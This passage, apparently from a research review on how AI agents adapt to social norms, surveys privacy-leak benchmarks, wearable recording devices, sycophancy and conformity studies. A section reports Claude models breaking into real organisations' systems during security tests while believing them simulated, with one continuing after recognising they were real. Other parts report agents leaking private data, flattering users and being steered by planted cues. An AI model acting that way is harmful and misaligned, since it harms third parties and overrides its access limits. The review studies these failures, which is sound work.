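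To decide which details were off limits, the researchers had a language model judge them in the roles of a person who distrusts organisations with her data, a pragmatist, and someone who finds most privacy worries overstated. A detail counted as protected only if the model objected to sharing it in all three roles and a privacy law or regulation supported the objection. A human checked 157 of these details and agreed with the judgement on 94.3 per cent of them.

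| Model and harness | Finished the task | Leaked in a single run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
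| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are much higher than an office should expect, because Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to tempt agents into oversharing and kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something. They also report no scores for people, and a hurried human assistant might have copied the note too. The differences between agents are more informative, although choosing tasks that an OpenAI model had failed may have put its successor at a disadvantage.

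The last column shows that the leaks are concentrated in some tasks. If Opus 5 in Claude Code had the same 32.5 per cent chance of leaking on every run of every task, it would leak at least once in five runs on about 86 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.675⁵). The actual figure is 46 per cent, so the agent must leak repeatedly on some tasks and seldom or never on others.

Agents were better at protecting information that looks secret. On average they leaked 17.1 per cent of the protected credit-card details and 29.4 per cent of social security numbers, compared with 76.5 per cent of booking details and 84.7 per cent of personal preferences. Some of the leaked preferences may have been harmless, since the human checker thought it was reasonable to share a few of them with a hotel. Agents leaked information from the calendar more often than from any other program.

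### Leaks over a series of tasks

Real assistants do many tasks in a row for the same person, and they could leak private information in any of them. PrivacyBench, by Staab and colleagues, tests this with 986 sequences of four to eight tasks involving email, calendars, notes and social media. New messages arrive between tasks, and every task can be completed without a leak. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it, and nothing in the messages labels it as confidential.

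Six models without special guidance avoided leaks in 68.1 to 89.5 per cent of individual tasks, but in only 13.0 to 52.9 per cent of whole sequences. This drop is about what independent errors would produce, since an agent that avoids leaks in 89.5 per cent of tasks should complete six in a row without one about 51 per cent of the time (0.895⁶). Depending on the model, 85.6 to 92.3 per cent of leaks happened in tasks that the agent otherwise did well, so a satisfied user would have no reason to suspect a leak.

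Telling an agent to protect privacy hardly helped. Staab and colleagues tried this with three models and compared it with PrivacyFlow, a procedure in which the agent plans its disclosures before it acts:

1. It rates how sensitive each piece of information is, and looks for moves between settings, such as from a family email to a public post.
2. It drafts a plan, noting whom each item is about, why someone created it, and what each recipient already knows.
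3. It works out what recipients could infer. In a pilot study, an agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review.
4. It checks each flow against the norms of the setting the information came from.
5. It goes ahead, removes or blurs details, refuses, or asks the user.

| Sequences without a leak | No guidance | Privacy instruction | PrivacyFlow |
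|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 50.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 46.5% | 75.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 58.8% |

The instruction may have failed because it doesn't help an agent notice which of the many facts in front of it matters, which was also the main difficulty in NormAct. PrivacyFlow makes the agent look for that fact, but Gemini 3.8 Flash took almost four times as long with it, and other models completed noticeably less of their work. The researchers examined 200 failures, and in about half of them the agent still chose more detail than the task required, for example a full street address when the recipient only needed to confirm a postcode.

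Asking the user improved the scores further. With GPT-5.4, the share of sequences that were free of leaks and at least half successful rose from 69.9 to 98.2 per cent when the researchers counted a user's approval as permission. However, the agent asked in 89.4 per cent of tasks, far more often than a real user would put up with, and the simulated user approved nearly everything. The scoring also lets the user consent on behalf of everyone else, so Ben could approve the release of Ana's appointment.

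Rank also affects how much agents leak. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of agents in simulated companies, found that they disclosed significantly more to superiors than to subordinates, and generally leaked less to outsiders than to people inside the company. Such an agent would be more likely to disclose Ana's appointment to her manager's manager than to the client.

### A present hidden on the desk

A household robot can violate someone's privacy just by moving the wrong object. Shen and colleagues tested this with a four-part test that used more than 400 scenarios in homes, offices and other places. Sixteen models received each scene as structured text that listed objects and their positions and, in most scenarios, described what the agent saw and heard.

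- Spotting a sensitive object, such as a passport, among other things on a table. With three other objects present, models named the right one 63.9 per cent of the time on average, and with thirty, 52.0 per cent. Fourteen of the models tended to take "sensitive" to mean dangerous or fragile, and picked out knives and glasses.
- Choosing the most appropriate of three actions as circumstances change, for example when a robot arrives to clean a room and finds a private meeting there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human raters 59 per cent of the time.
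- Inferring a wish for privacy that conflicts with a task. Someone hides a present on a desk, and the robot then receives an order to clear the desk.
- Recognising when something matters more than privacy, such as a cry for help from the flat next door. Given a choice of two actions, models were right at least 95 per cent of the time.

The third part shows the largest gap between judging and acting. When models had to write a plan, they disturbed or revealed the hidden object in 71 to 98 per cent of trials. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort did so in 78 per cent, yet it was right every time when it only had to choose the best of three actions in such scenes. The choice was easier, since two of the three actions left the object alone, but the model could clearly identify moving the present as wrong and still treated "move everything" as an order without exceptions when it wrote a plan.

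All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the human ratings came from only five people, who were familiar with American norms. The scenes were also described in text, so the models didn't have to notice the present themselves. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (2026) argues that tests using text or single images can't expose failures that depend on perception and arise only as an agent moves around.

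### Rules that users state and later change

If an agent can't be trusted to infer what people want kept private, it could let them tell it. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, 2026) built SocialBot, which talks to people in Microsoft Teams. Users tell it what food, drink and academic subjects they like, and who may know. Other people can then ask it what a user likes.

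SocialBot shares nothing about a person without that person's permission. People change their minds and seldom withdraw what they said before, so their permissions and prohibitions can conflict. When they do, the prohibition overrides the permission unless the permission came later and has the same or a narrower scope. The researchers illustrate this rule with a woman's medical records.

| Karli says | She also says | What the agent may do |
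|---|---|---|
| Don't share my medical records. | Later: you may tell my husband my prescriptions. | Tell him the prescriptions and nothing else |
| Share my health conditions with my children. | Later: don't share my medical records. | Share nothing |
| You may share my medical records. | Before or after: don't tell my husband my prescriptions. | Share the records, but not the prescriptions with him |
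| You may share my medical records. | Before or after: don't upset my husband. | Share them unless it would upset him |

The principle errs on the side of withholding information. Suppose Ana tells the agent not to discuss her appointments with Ben, and a month later says that it can answer anyone's questions about her schedule. The agent will still refuse Ben because the new permission is broader than the old prohibition. Before the agent will discuss her appointments with him, Ana has to remember the prohibition and lift it specifically.

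SocialBot builds the check into the program that produces the answer, so it can't answer unless the check succeeds. PrivacyFlow instead gives an approved plan to a language model, which may depart from it. SocialBot answered all 1,536 test dialogues correctly, but this mostly confirms that the program follows its own logic, because the researchers generated the dialogues to cover the kinds of conflict it was built to resolve. They tested only one kind of action, sharing preferences. SocialBot also considers only one person's rules at a time, so it can't weigh Ana's wishes against her father's when the appointment is his.

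SocialBot's refusals also reveal that it has information, as the meeting assistant's would. It replies that it doesn't know when it has no information, but "Sorry I can't say" when it has information it may not share.

### People who never chose the device

A bystander is someone an agent observes who did not choose to use it. She can't give SocialBot her rules, because she has no account and may not know it exists. Wearable devices with microphones and cameras turn many more people into bystanders.

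The obvious solution is to ask people before recording them. In *AI devices that see, listen and record*, CNN reporter Eadicicco describes trying this over several months while wearing Meta's glasses, Amazon's Bee wristband and a clip-on recorder from Plaud. Recording with permission felt natural at networking events but odd at a game night with friends, and even in a meeting with one colleague, although she asks for permission all the time as a journalist. The devices often ended up in a drawer or her backpack.

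Asking people for permission to record them is awkward. Friends playing a board game now have to decide whether they mind, and anyone who does has to spoil the mood by saying so. Some will agree just to get on with the game. A wearer can avoid this by not asking, and other wearers may be less scrupulous about consent than a journalist would be.

The devices differ in what they collect, what they keep, and what other people can notice. In September, Apple (2026) announced Live Rewind and Siri Recap for its Watch Series 12, both due in a test version later in the year. Amazon says that Bee learns from conversations, emails and other information its user shares, and that it stores no audio. Meta (2026) says a white light on its glasses blinks when the wearer captures something for the gallery.

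| Device | Takes in | Keeps | Signal to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch, Live Rewind | The last 15 seconds of speech, when the wearer presses a button twice | A text snippet, which disappears unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it | A chime, even in silent mode, and a display on the watch |
| Apple Watch, Siri Recap | Conversations, whenever the wearer has it on | A summary but no audio | Apple describes none |
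| Amazon Bee | Conversations, and whatever else the user shares | What it has learned, but no audio | A green light |
| Meta glasses | Photos and video, and the surroundings when the wearer uses an AI feature | Photos and videos in a gallery | A white light |

The Apple Watch gives a clearer warning for Live Rewind, which shows only 15 seconds of conversation and sounds a chime, than for Siri Recap, which can take notes all day. Apple describes a notification to the wearer when a schedule turns Siri Recap on or off, but none for the people she is talking to. It advises her to consider those around her. The summaries don't identify speakers, but they will include a name if somebody said it aloud, and in a conversation between two people the wearer can usually tell who said what.

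BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* points out that the light on the Bee wristband is easy to miss. BGR also found that Bee's privacy notice allowed it to collect voice patterns, health data and location, and to share data with outside AI services. The wristband also infers its wearer's state of mind, not always correctly.

Meta has put more effort into the light on its glasses. The camera switches off if someone covers the light, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports an update that also switches it off if the glasses detect tampering. But the light is mainly meant to show that the wearer is taking photos or videos to keep. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) treats AI features that analyze the surroundings in the moment as fundamentally different from photography. Bystanders would most want to know about a live AI session, and the retailer Sunglass Hut states that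 the light stays on throughout one.

### What the law requires

United States federal law lets people record conversations they take part in, but California and several other states require everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. Rules about recordings are harder to apply to a device that writes a summary and never stores the sound.

In the European Union, data protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for collecting personal data and to collect no more than it needs. The law exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, so it may not cover a woman who uses her glasses at a family dinner, but it does apply to the company that processes what the glasses capture. Shivam reports that Ireland's regulator questioned whether Meta's glasses gave people enough notice, and that Meta then enlarged the light and made it blink. In its 2026 guidance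 on connected consumer products, the British regulator asks for consent that is real, specific and freely given. An employee whose manager wears a recording bracelet to their meetings may find it hard to give such consent.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. Under the guidelines, the exceptions are also narrow, so an employer can't justify monitoring staff for stress on health grounds. Tiredness counts as a physical state, not an emotion, so the ban doesn't cover systems that warn drowsy pilots.

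Suppose Ana's firm is in Dublin. The assistant may note that Ben raised his voice, since the Act does not treat an obvious expression as an emotion. But it can't infer from his voice that he is angry. The ban doesn't apply if the assistant infers his anger from the wording of his email, although that inference may be just as intrusive and just as wrong. The ban protects staff and students but not customers, so a call centre can still track callers' anger from their voices if it tells them and follows the Act's other rules.

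The ban takes away little that an adaptive agent could have relied on. An assistant has to stick to what Ben said and did, but the voice models described earlier were almost useless at predicting how excited speakers felt.

### On-device processing, deletion and signals

Processing data on the device limits who else receives it. Live Rewind turns speech into text on the watch and phone. Siri Recap sends a condensed transcript to Apple's servers after removing signs of the conversation's tone, and Apple says it can't read or keep the text. Meta's glasses have a setting that sends photos and videos to Meta for processing and temporary storage, and EFF, a digital rights group, advises owners to turn it off. Leaving it on can expose footage to human reviewers, as eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reports, and sources in an investigation said automatic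 blurring had not always hidden identifying details in the footage reviewed.

These protections guard against the company and outsiders but do little to restrict the wearer, who is the recipient that matters to Ben. She can read the summary of what he told her in confidence and export it to another app.

Deletion has a similar gap. Siri Recap deletes the audio immediately, and users can set the summaries to disappear within seven days, but anything they choose to save stays. A summary is also easier to search and forward than an hour of audio, and Apple warns that it may be wrong. Deleting the audio protects Ben from people who would replay his words, but it also removes his best evidence if a summary records that he promised to finish the report by Friday when he said only that he would try.

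A signal alerts people that a device is recording, but doesn't give them a way to refuse. Somebody at the next table in a restaurant can see a blinking light and still have no practical way to keep her voice out of the recording. Biometric Update reports that Meta has rejected an audible warning because it considers one loud enough to reach everybody nearby impractical. Apple's chime shows that sound can work for a brief, deliberate act at close range. It would be unbearable for a feature that listens all day, so a good signal is hardest to design for the devices that most need it. Yadav suggests that companies test products with the people sitting opposite the wearer, and let bystanders request deletion without becoming customers.

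An agent can also be given less information. Staab and colleagues mention an earlier system, AirGapAgent, which limits an agent to the data its task requires before it deals with outsiders. During team meetings, Ana's assistant could have access only to the times she is busy, not the reasons. It could then tell Ben that she is out until noon, but couldn't reveal anything about the hospital, however cleverly he asked. It would also have no information that this is a bad morning to call her, so it might try if Ben asked it to.

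## Misreading a situation and adapting too much

An agent misreads a situation when it acts on a wrong belief about the social context. For example, if Ana's assistant can see only that she is busy, it may mistake her hospital visit for an ordinary meeting and call her during it. An agent can also read a situation correctly but adapt too much, for instance by agreeing with Ana when she blames Ben for her own mistake. Better information might prevent the call, but it wouldn't stop the agent from agreeing with Ana, because the agent already knew the mistake was hers.

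### Wrong about a person

At a game night with friends, Eadicicco mentioned that she would move to a new apartment in the autumn. Amazon's Bee wristband later reminded her to book movers for October, which she found useful. It also told her that the move seemed to be causing anxiety about "stability" and her "sense of home", and suggested that she photograph a favourite corner of her current place. She did not feel anxious and hadn't meant to give that impression.

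Both messages came from the same remark. The reminder relied only on her statement that she was moving, while the second message required a guess about her state of mind. The guess was plausible, since many people find moving stressful, but Bee presented it as something her words had revealed.

Amazon replied that such insights can be less precise early on, when Bee has little context, and that users can mark them as inaccurate. That option helps a wearer who reads the message and corrects it. If a wristband drew a similar conclusion about one of the wearer's friends, the friend would probably never see it.

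### Wrong about who the user is

Since January 2026, ChatGPT has estimated whether each user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate draws on the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics users talk about, and explains that the system can treat someone as a minor even if they gave an adult's date of birth. ChatGPT automatically places users it identifies as minors in a separate version with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

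An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly places in its teen version loses access to some material, such as romantic role play and graphic violence. To get it back, she has to send a live selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which deletes the images within seven days and does not pass them to OpenAI. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* points out that many people mind the extra click less than having to hand over more personal details because a chatbot misjudged them.

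A teenager given the adult version by mistake may see depictions of self-harm or advice on extreme dieting, and has little reason to report it. Complaints therefore come mostly from adults, and their number is a poor measure of how many teenagers the system misses.

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* says that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age, and that the company will use the under-18 version when it is unsure. This implies that OpenAI considers missing a teenager worse than restricting an adult. If it is nine times as bad, the protections should apply whenever the probability that the user is a minor exceeds 0.1. Such a low threshold can restrict many adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and that the system flags 90 of them along with 90 of the 900 adults. Half of the people in the under-18 version would then be adults.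 OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rates, so outsiders can't work out the real share.

Even a correct age estimate protects a teenager only if the teen version behaves as it should. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports on tests by the non-profit Common Sense Media. Its reviewers found that the new version did not act very differently from the previous one in alerting parents to trouble, avoiding acting like a friend, or helping with homework without simply doing it.

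### Wrong about the community

An agent can know its user well and still misjudge what the people around her find acceptable. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares four models' predictions with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The participants rated 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking, flirting and reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations, and the models predicted the average ratings in each society.

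All four models underestimated how much societies differ. In the table, s is the spread of a model's estimates across societies divided by the real spread, and r is the correlation between the estimates and the survey. Both are averages over the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

| Model | Spread (s) | Correlation (r) | Gain over one rating for the whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 2% |
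| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 9% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. Imagine an agent that ignores culture and uses the survey's worldwide average for each behaviour and situation. Compared with this agent, a model that adapts its estimate to each society reduces the squared error by a share of

2rs − s²

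This is positive only if r is more than half of s. The calculation leaves out errors in a model's overall level and treats the averages as describing a typical case. On this measure, three of the four models gained almost nothing by telling societies apart. A designer also shouldn't simply stretch a model's estimates until the differences are as large as the real ones, because with s = 1 the model would do worse than the worldwide average unless r was above 0.5.

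The models distinguished societies fairly well on kissing and flirting, but poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences over what is vulgar. Prompts in local languages raised the correlations by only 0.04 to 0.12. No model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

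When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the United States came second for the fourth. An agent that doesn't know where it is will therefore probably apply its idea of American manners.

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) tested older models on conversational style and concluded that they do best with Western norms. GPT-4.1 was right 70.8 per cent of the time for America and 47.9 per cent for Korea, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did as well for Nigeria as for America. All the scores are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 judgements per country, so a gap of four percentage points would be a difference of two answers.

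### Wrong about the kind of situation

The most harmful of these misreadings was about what kind of activity was going on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In these tests, a model has to find secret information on a made-up company's computers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

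The models took the real systems they reached for pieces of the exercise. A realistic appearance did not refute this, since designers make such tests realistic on purpose. But other signs emerged, and the three models responded to them differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised, in all four of its runs, that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped for this reason.
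- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then talked itself back into believing in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and didn't revisit the question.
- An internal research model treated its targets as simulated for most of its run. It then found that one of them had no connection with the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

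Mythos 5 later mistook the automated reactions of outside systems for scripted parts of the test. If a model assumes that the simulation can imitate anything, nothing it observes can count as evidence against that assumption.

The models also needed to be far more certain than they were that the target was simulated. If succeeding in a simulation is worth 1 and attacking a real organisation does 1,000 worth of harm, continuing is justified only when the chance that the target is real is below about 0.1 per cent. A model could reasonably think a simulation was much more likely and still have to stop.

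Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models were doing the task they had received under a false belief. The company has an interest in this reading, but its account supports a good deal of it. Anthropic also holds that Mythos 5 went further than it should have whatever it believed, and that even the model that stopped did so later than it should have. The third model was the newest, but these were six runs out of 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, under different conditions, so they can't show that newer models are more careful. (The next section deals with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.)

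### Cues that somebody has planted

The false statement about internet access was an honest mistake, but people can also mislead an agent on purpose. They can put up a false sign, send a message in a manager's name, or tell an agent that a real task is only practice. If an agent adapts to cues, anyone who can produce those cues has some control over how it behaves.

An agent can weigh a cue by how hard it is to fake. An entry in the staff directory is better evidence of someone's role than a job title typed under a message. The agent can also accept cues that would only make it more careful, and look for confirmation of those that would make it less careful. If a stranger writes that a client has joined the call, the agent can share less without checking, but if he writes that Ana is happy for everyone to hear about her treatment, it should check with Ana. One drawback is that a prankster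 could keep the agent quiet by repeatedly and falsely saying that clients are present.

### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

An agent over-adapts when it reads a situation correctly but gives in when it should not. The user or group really does want the behaviour, which is not the case in over-imitation.

The best-studied form of adapting too much is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users too readily or flattering them. Users are often right, so a test of sycophancy has to separate justified agreement from unjustified agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each user claim for validity, stakes and openness, so that a model loses marks only for agreeing with a claim that needed correcting.

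Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven models affirmed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be at fault, but on average the models said that the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. A model that excuses people this often is not much use as a second opinion, although some individual voters may have sided with the writers too, and the verdicts probably reflect American norms.

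Cheng and colleagues then tested how this affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about somebody else's dispute and an AI's response to it. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. Some participants had a sycophantic model, and the others had a model that did not automatically take their side.

| Sycophantic model compared with the other | Someone else's dispute | Participant's own conflict |
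|---|---|---|
| Belief that they, or the person in the story, were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

The sycophantic responses mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be part of the reason. Because both groups received advice, the experiments can't separate the harm done by flattery from the good done by a more critical answer. They also measured what people intended to do about the conflict, not what they did.

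The bottom row shows why sycophancy is hard to remove. Participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who trains on users' ratings will reward sycophancy. An agent that learns from sanctions has the same problem. If Ana turns cold whenever the agent contradicts her, and the agent has good normative competence, it will learn to stop.

Reading social cues well can also make an agent give in to users more. *SyPS* (2026) found that sycophancy depends on cues in the user's message, such as confidence, distress or a wish for validation. A considerate friend also responds to distress, but she does so by choosing a better moment or gentler words, without changing her mind about who was at fault.

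This line is difficult to draw in a test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes four forms of social sycophancy: affirming the user's view or behaviour, softening criticism, accepting her description of the situation, and taking her side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. Softening criticism is often just good manners, but it becomes over-adaptation when the criticism is so soft that Ana doesn't notice it.

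### Going along with a group

Several people or agents can put more pressure on an agent than one can. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 models answer questions alone, then answer them again after being told what other models had supposedly answered. The table shows how often a model gave up a correct answer for the others' wrong one.

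| What the model heard | General knowledge | Hard science | Recall of single facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four identical wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, stated with great certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| The same, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

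Guesswork explains part of this, since a model that guessed the right answer has no reason to keep it. Hussain and Nielbo tested open models of moderate size. Even among the answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer, four peers overturned 14.7 per cent in general knowledge and 34.4 per cent in hard science. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested more advanced models and found that they all conformed too, mainly when the group's answer was close to their own.

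Telling a model to stand firm helps less than it seems to, because the model also accepts fewer corrections. Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often a model that had been wrong accepted a correct answer from the group. The strongest earlier method, a prompt called Reflection, raised the share of correct general-knowledge answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the prompt is worthwhile only if the group wrongly contradicts a correct agent more than about 1.9 times (15.3 / 7.9) as often as it rightly contradicts a mistaken one. All five prompts that asked for an immediate answer had a similar tradeoff.

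Only step-by-step reasoning before answering improved both figures. In subjects such as mathematics, where the models could work out the answer, it helped them keep 7.2 points more of their correct answers and accept 9.6 points more corrections. It brought no such gain in subjects that depend on memory, where the models could not use it to check an answer independently of the group.

These experiments are about facts, but a group's agreement is better evidence about its own customs. If everyone at Ana's firm says that people wear jackets to present to clients, their agreement largely makes it true, and the agent has nothing further to check. They could still all be wrong about how many hours a project took. Suppose the whole team rounds up the hours it bills, and Ben asks the agent to fill in his timesheet. The agent would be right to conclude that the team expects forty hours, but it would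 over-adapt if it entered forty when the records show thirty-four. It can check the records independently of the team, and the client who pays for the extra six hours has no part in the team's agreement.

### The argument for adapting

With so many ways to go wrong, an agent might do better to follow the same rules everywhere. The argument for letting it adapt has three premises:

1. Proper conduct varies with the setting.
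2. The agent can tell settings apart.
3. Its errors cost less than those of a fixed rule.

Critics of the first premise can reply that only expectations vary, and that what people ought to do stays the same. If a team expects women to take the minutes, that doesn't make the practice proper. But a fixed principle can require different acts in different settings. Respecting a host means taking off your shoes in one home and keeping them on in another. This defends the premise for manners, but it gives no reason to think that protection from cruelty or fraud should vary too.

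The evidence on culture and on mistaken settings counts directly against the second premise. In the survey comparison, the four models also tended to judge the same behaviours accurately and the same ones inaccurately, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.90. A second model would therefore often repeat the first one's mistake, whereas a second new colleague might not misjudge the same custom.

Defenders can answer that agents mostly work in places they know. Eriksson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most participants did. This argument works for Ana's office, where colleagues can correct the assistant every day, but it is much weaker for an agent on its first day in Algiers. A fixed rule doesn't prevent misreading either, because an agent that can't tell who is a client can't follow a rule about clients.

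The third premise depends less on how often an agent errs than on how bad its worst errors are. Suppose that in 1,000 situations a fixed rule causes mild offence 200 times, and an adaptive agent only 50 times. If each offence does 1 unit of harm, the adaptive agent does a quarter as much harm as the rule. But if one of those 50 errors does 1,000 units of harm, the adaptive agent's total rises to 1,049, against 200 for the rule. Anthropic's incidents were of this kind. The company thinks the models would probably never have reached the internet if the prompt had plainly specified which systems they could access.

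But fixed rules can also fail badly. If the assistant may never tell anyone where Ana is, it will refuse to tell her child's school in an emergency. The third premise is therefore plausible where a misreading would at worst cause embarrassment, and doubtful where it could do serious or permanent harm.

### Fixed limits with adaptable manners

These replies point to a compromise in which the agent adapts its manners but keeps certain limits everywhere. For example, it can learn whether people in Lisbon want a project number at the top of a message, but it would not falsify an invoice even if that were the custom there.

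To follow the compromise unaided, an agent has to know which norms are universal and which are local. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ScopeBench* with 975 norms that they classed as universal, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 from particular cultures, such as not standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. When 21 models labelled each norm, they mistook a local custom for a universal norm at most 7.6 per cent of the time. The rate at which they mistook a universal norm for a local custom ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 4 Scout to 70 per cent for GPT-4.1.

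The 70 per cent figure depends on how the researchers put the question. When they asked, one country at a time, whether a norm was specific to that country's culture, no model tied more than 1.9 per cent of the universal norms to any country. GPT-4.1's labels are therefore weak evidence that it would abandon a protection when a user came from somewhere else.

Liang and colleagues also showed the models false statements about norms and classed 29 to 51 per cent of the responses as harmful, excluding one model that systematically refused the task. Six models that had labelled more than 97 per cent of the norms correctly still gave harmful responses to 40 to 42 per cent of the statements, which is consistent with the gap between knowing and acting found in earlier tests. But "harmful" is a strong word for many of these responses. Only 975 of the 5,671 statements presented a universal norm as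 local. The rest exaggerated the reach of a custom or assigned it to a neighbouring country, and mistakes of this kind, such as placing a table custom in the wrong country, can be harmless.

A designer can avoid some of this by giving the agent a written list of limits, so that it doesn't have to sort norms for itself. People will disagree about what belongs on the list. *ScopeBench* drew many of its universal norms from human-rights documents and safety tests, and kept a norm only if at least two of three reviewers accepted its label. A short list of serious harms will cause less disagreement than a long one, but it will leave more to the agent's judgement.

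A limit can also fail because the agent misreads the facts that determine whether it applies. "Never attack a real organisation" would not have stopped Mythos 5, which had already written much the same thing and then decided that nothing around it was real. A limit works better if it doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation. Software that blocks every connection outside the exercise would have prevented the attack regardless of what the model believed. Similarly, an assistant can't reveal the reasons for Ana's absences if it has no access to them.

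An agent that softens its tone for an upset user may also soften its verdict until it is false. The designer could let the tone vary freely but require the verdict to stay the same, then test this by sending the agent the same facts in a calm message and in an upset one.

### When the agent is still unsure

An agent that doubts its reading can ask, choose an act it can undo, or leave the matter to a person.

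Bee could have asked Eadicicco how she felt about the move, or stopped after the reminder. But an agent asks only if it has doubts, and it misreads many situations without having any. Asking does little against sycophancy. If Ana wants to hear that she was right to shout at Ben, asking her what she would like to hear will only confirm that. Questions also take people's time, so an agent can't check every cue.

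Choosing reversible acts limits the harm from misreadings that nobody notices at first. This is an argument for OpenAI's default to the teen version, since an adult can leave it by proving her age, but a teenager given the adult version can't unsee what he has read. However, the agent has to assume its reading is wrong when it judges whether an act is reversible. Otherwise, a model that is sure it is in a simulation will treat every act as reversible and find no reason to hold back.

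Leaving the matter to a person works only if that person is paying attention and knows more than the agent. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but the company didn't find them until late July, when it went back through its records. Its staff also wrongly believed, as the models did, that the machines had no internet access. If Mythos 5 had asked them whether this was a simulation, they might well have said yes. It would have done better to report that the machine seemed to be connected to the internet and ask whether it should be.

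## What tests of social adaptation can show

A test of social adaptation compares what an agent did with what it should have done. Somebody has to decide what it should have done, and people often disagree.

### Turning ratings into a correct answer

Suppose seven out of ten people find it acceptable for the assistant to tell Ana's team that she has "a medical appointment", and three don't. Most benchmarks need one correct answer, so the researchers would mark it as acceptable. An agent that always sides with the majority then gets a perfect score, even if three people in ten object every time.

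How much this matters depends on whether the same three people dissent in every scene. If they do, perhaps because they have been ill themselves and remember the gossip, the agent fails them every time. If the dissenters change from scene to scene, everybody is unhappy now and then. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they keep each person's ratings.

For EgoNormia, the video test of norms, Rezaei and colleagues themselves settled any disagreement between the two people who checked each question. They also rejected 58.3 per cent of the items initially sampled, for several reasons. The human score of 92.4 per cent therefore shows how far people agree on the questions that were kept, and is weak evidence of how often they agree in ordinary life. Even on these questions, agreement was lower when people had to mark every sensible option instead of the best one, with their selections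 overlapping the answer key by 85.1 per cent.

AgentCIScope, the test of privacy in office tasks, did not penalize an agent for sharing a detail if only the most distrustful of the three simulated raters objected. The leaks it did count are therefore hard to dispute, but it misses those that only the people who care most about privacy would object to.

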